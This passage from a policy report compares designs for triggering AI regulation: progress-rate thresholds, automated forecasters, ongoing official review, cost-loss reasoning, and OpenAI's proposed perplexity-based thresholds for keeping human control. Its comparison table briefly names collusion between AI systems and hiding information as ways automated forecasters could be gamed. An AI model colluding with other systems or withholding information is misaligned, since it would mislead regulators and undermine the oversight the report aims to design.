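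The proposal does not specify a threshold. Abaluck considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but that gives little guidance about a 0.1% chance. He suggests that regulators might combine several risks by using only the largest. Under that rule, five independent risks of 0.9% each would not exceed a 1% threshold, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be over 4%.

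Abaluck also acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how much each measure would reduce the risk. His forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which one. A regulator who applied the cost-loss rule to these forecasts would have to estimate separately how much of the loss a pause would avoid.

### Continuing assessment without automatic triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise against committing to a response in advance. They argue that useful thresholds are hard to specify, that people dispute what a result means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

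Officials would follow indicators in five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing, and skills that matter for national security. Some readings would require them to review their plans, but wouldn't determine what they did. Examples include AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

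Different policies would depend on different evidence. Security measures would be introduced before a model's release, in response to the capabilities it has demonstrated, while help for displaced workers could wait for observed changes in the labour market. Governments would have to set up a way to pay for that help in advance, because legislation takes years.

The lack of response to past milestones also supports using binding triggers, which might have led officials to act on readings they were otherwise free to ignore. However, exam results were not thresholds for any particular danger, so ignoring them may have been sensible.

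Reviews also take time. If officials need two months to decide, the nine months become eleven, and with a four-month doubling time the margin rises from 4.8 to 6.7. A deadline for each review would at least let whoever sets the trigger allow for the delay.

### Choosing between the designs

| | Rate-of-progress trigger | Automated forecasters | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Rare at five times the trend | Unknown until tested; each could halt a company | Cheap, since they lead only to a review |
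| Missed warnings | Late by design; can miss a single dangerous skill | Likely if the forecasters share a blind spot | Officials may see the warning and not act |
| Gaming | Delaying releases; training for the benchmarks | Hiding information; collusion between AI systems | Disputing what a reading means |
| Dependence on companies' data | Low for released models, high for internal ones | Very high | Varies by indicator; high for AI research |
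| Who acts | The company, or a regulator if one gets the power | A government agency or its contractor | Officials, case by case |

The cost-loss rule is a reason to trigger cheap actions automatically and have a person review expensive ones. Suppose the possible loss is $1 billion. If a $1 million round of extra tests would lead to safeguards that prevent the loss, the tests are worth running whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. Even if 99 of every 100 alarms were false, the tests would save ten times their cost on average, so there is little reason to debate each alarm. A $500 million pause that would prevent the same loss is worthwhile only above 50%, so someone should check the evidence before ordering it.

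On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common thresholds for all leading developers, who would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The main measurement would be perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text), alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

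Perplexity is a weak basis for a shared trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable through reasoning without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is the kind of problem Goodhart's law describes. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

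Who applies the rule can matter as much as the indicator. Abaluck argues that companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they might cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. Society should want the safeguard if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. Using the same forecast and rule, a company that would lose only $10 billion in the disaster would wait until the probability reached 10%.
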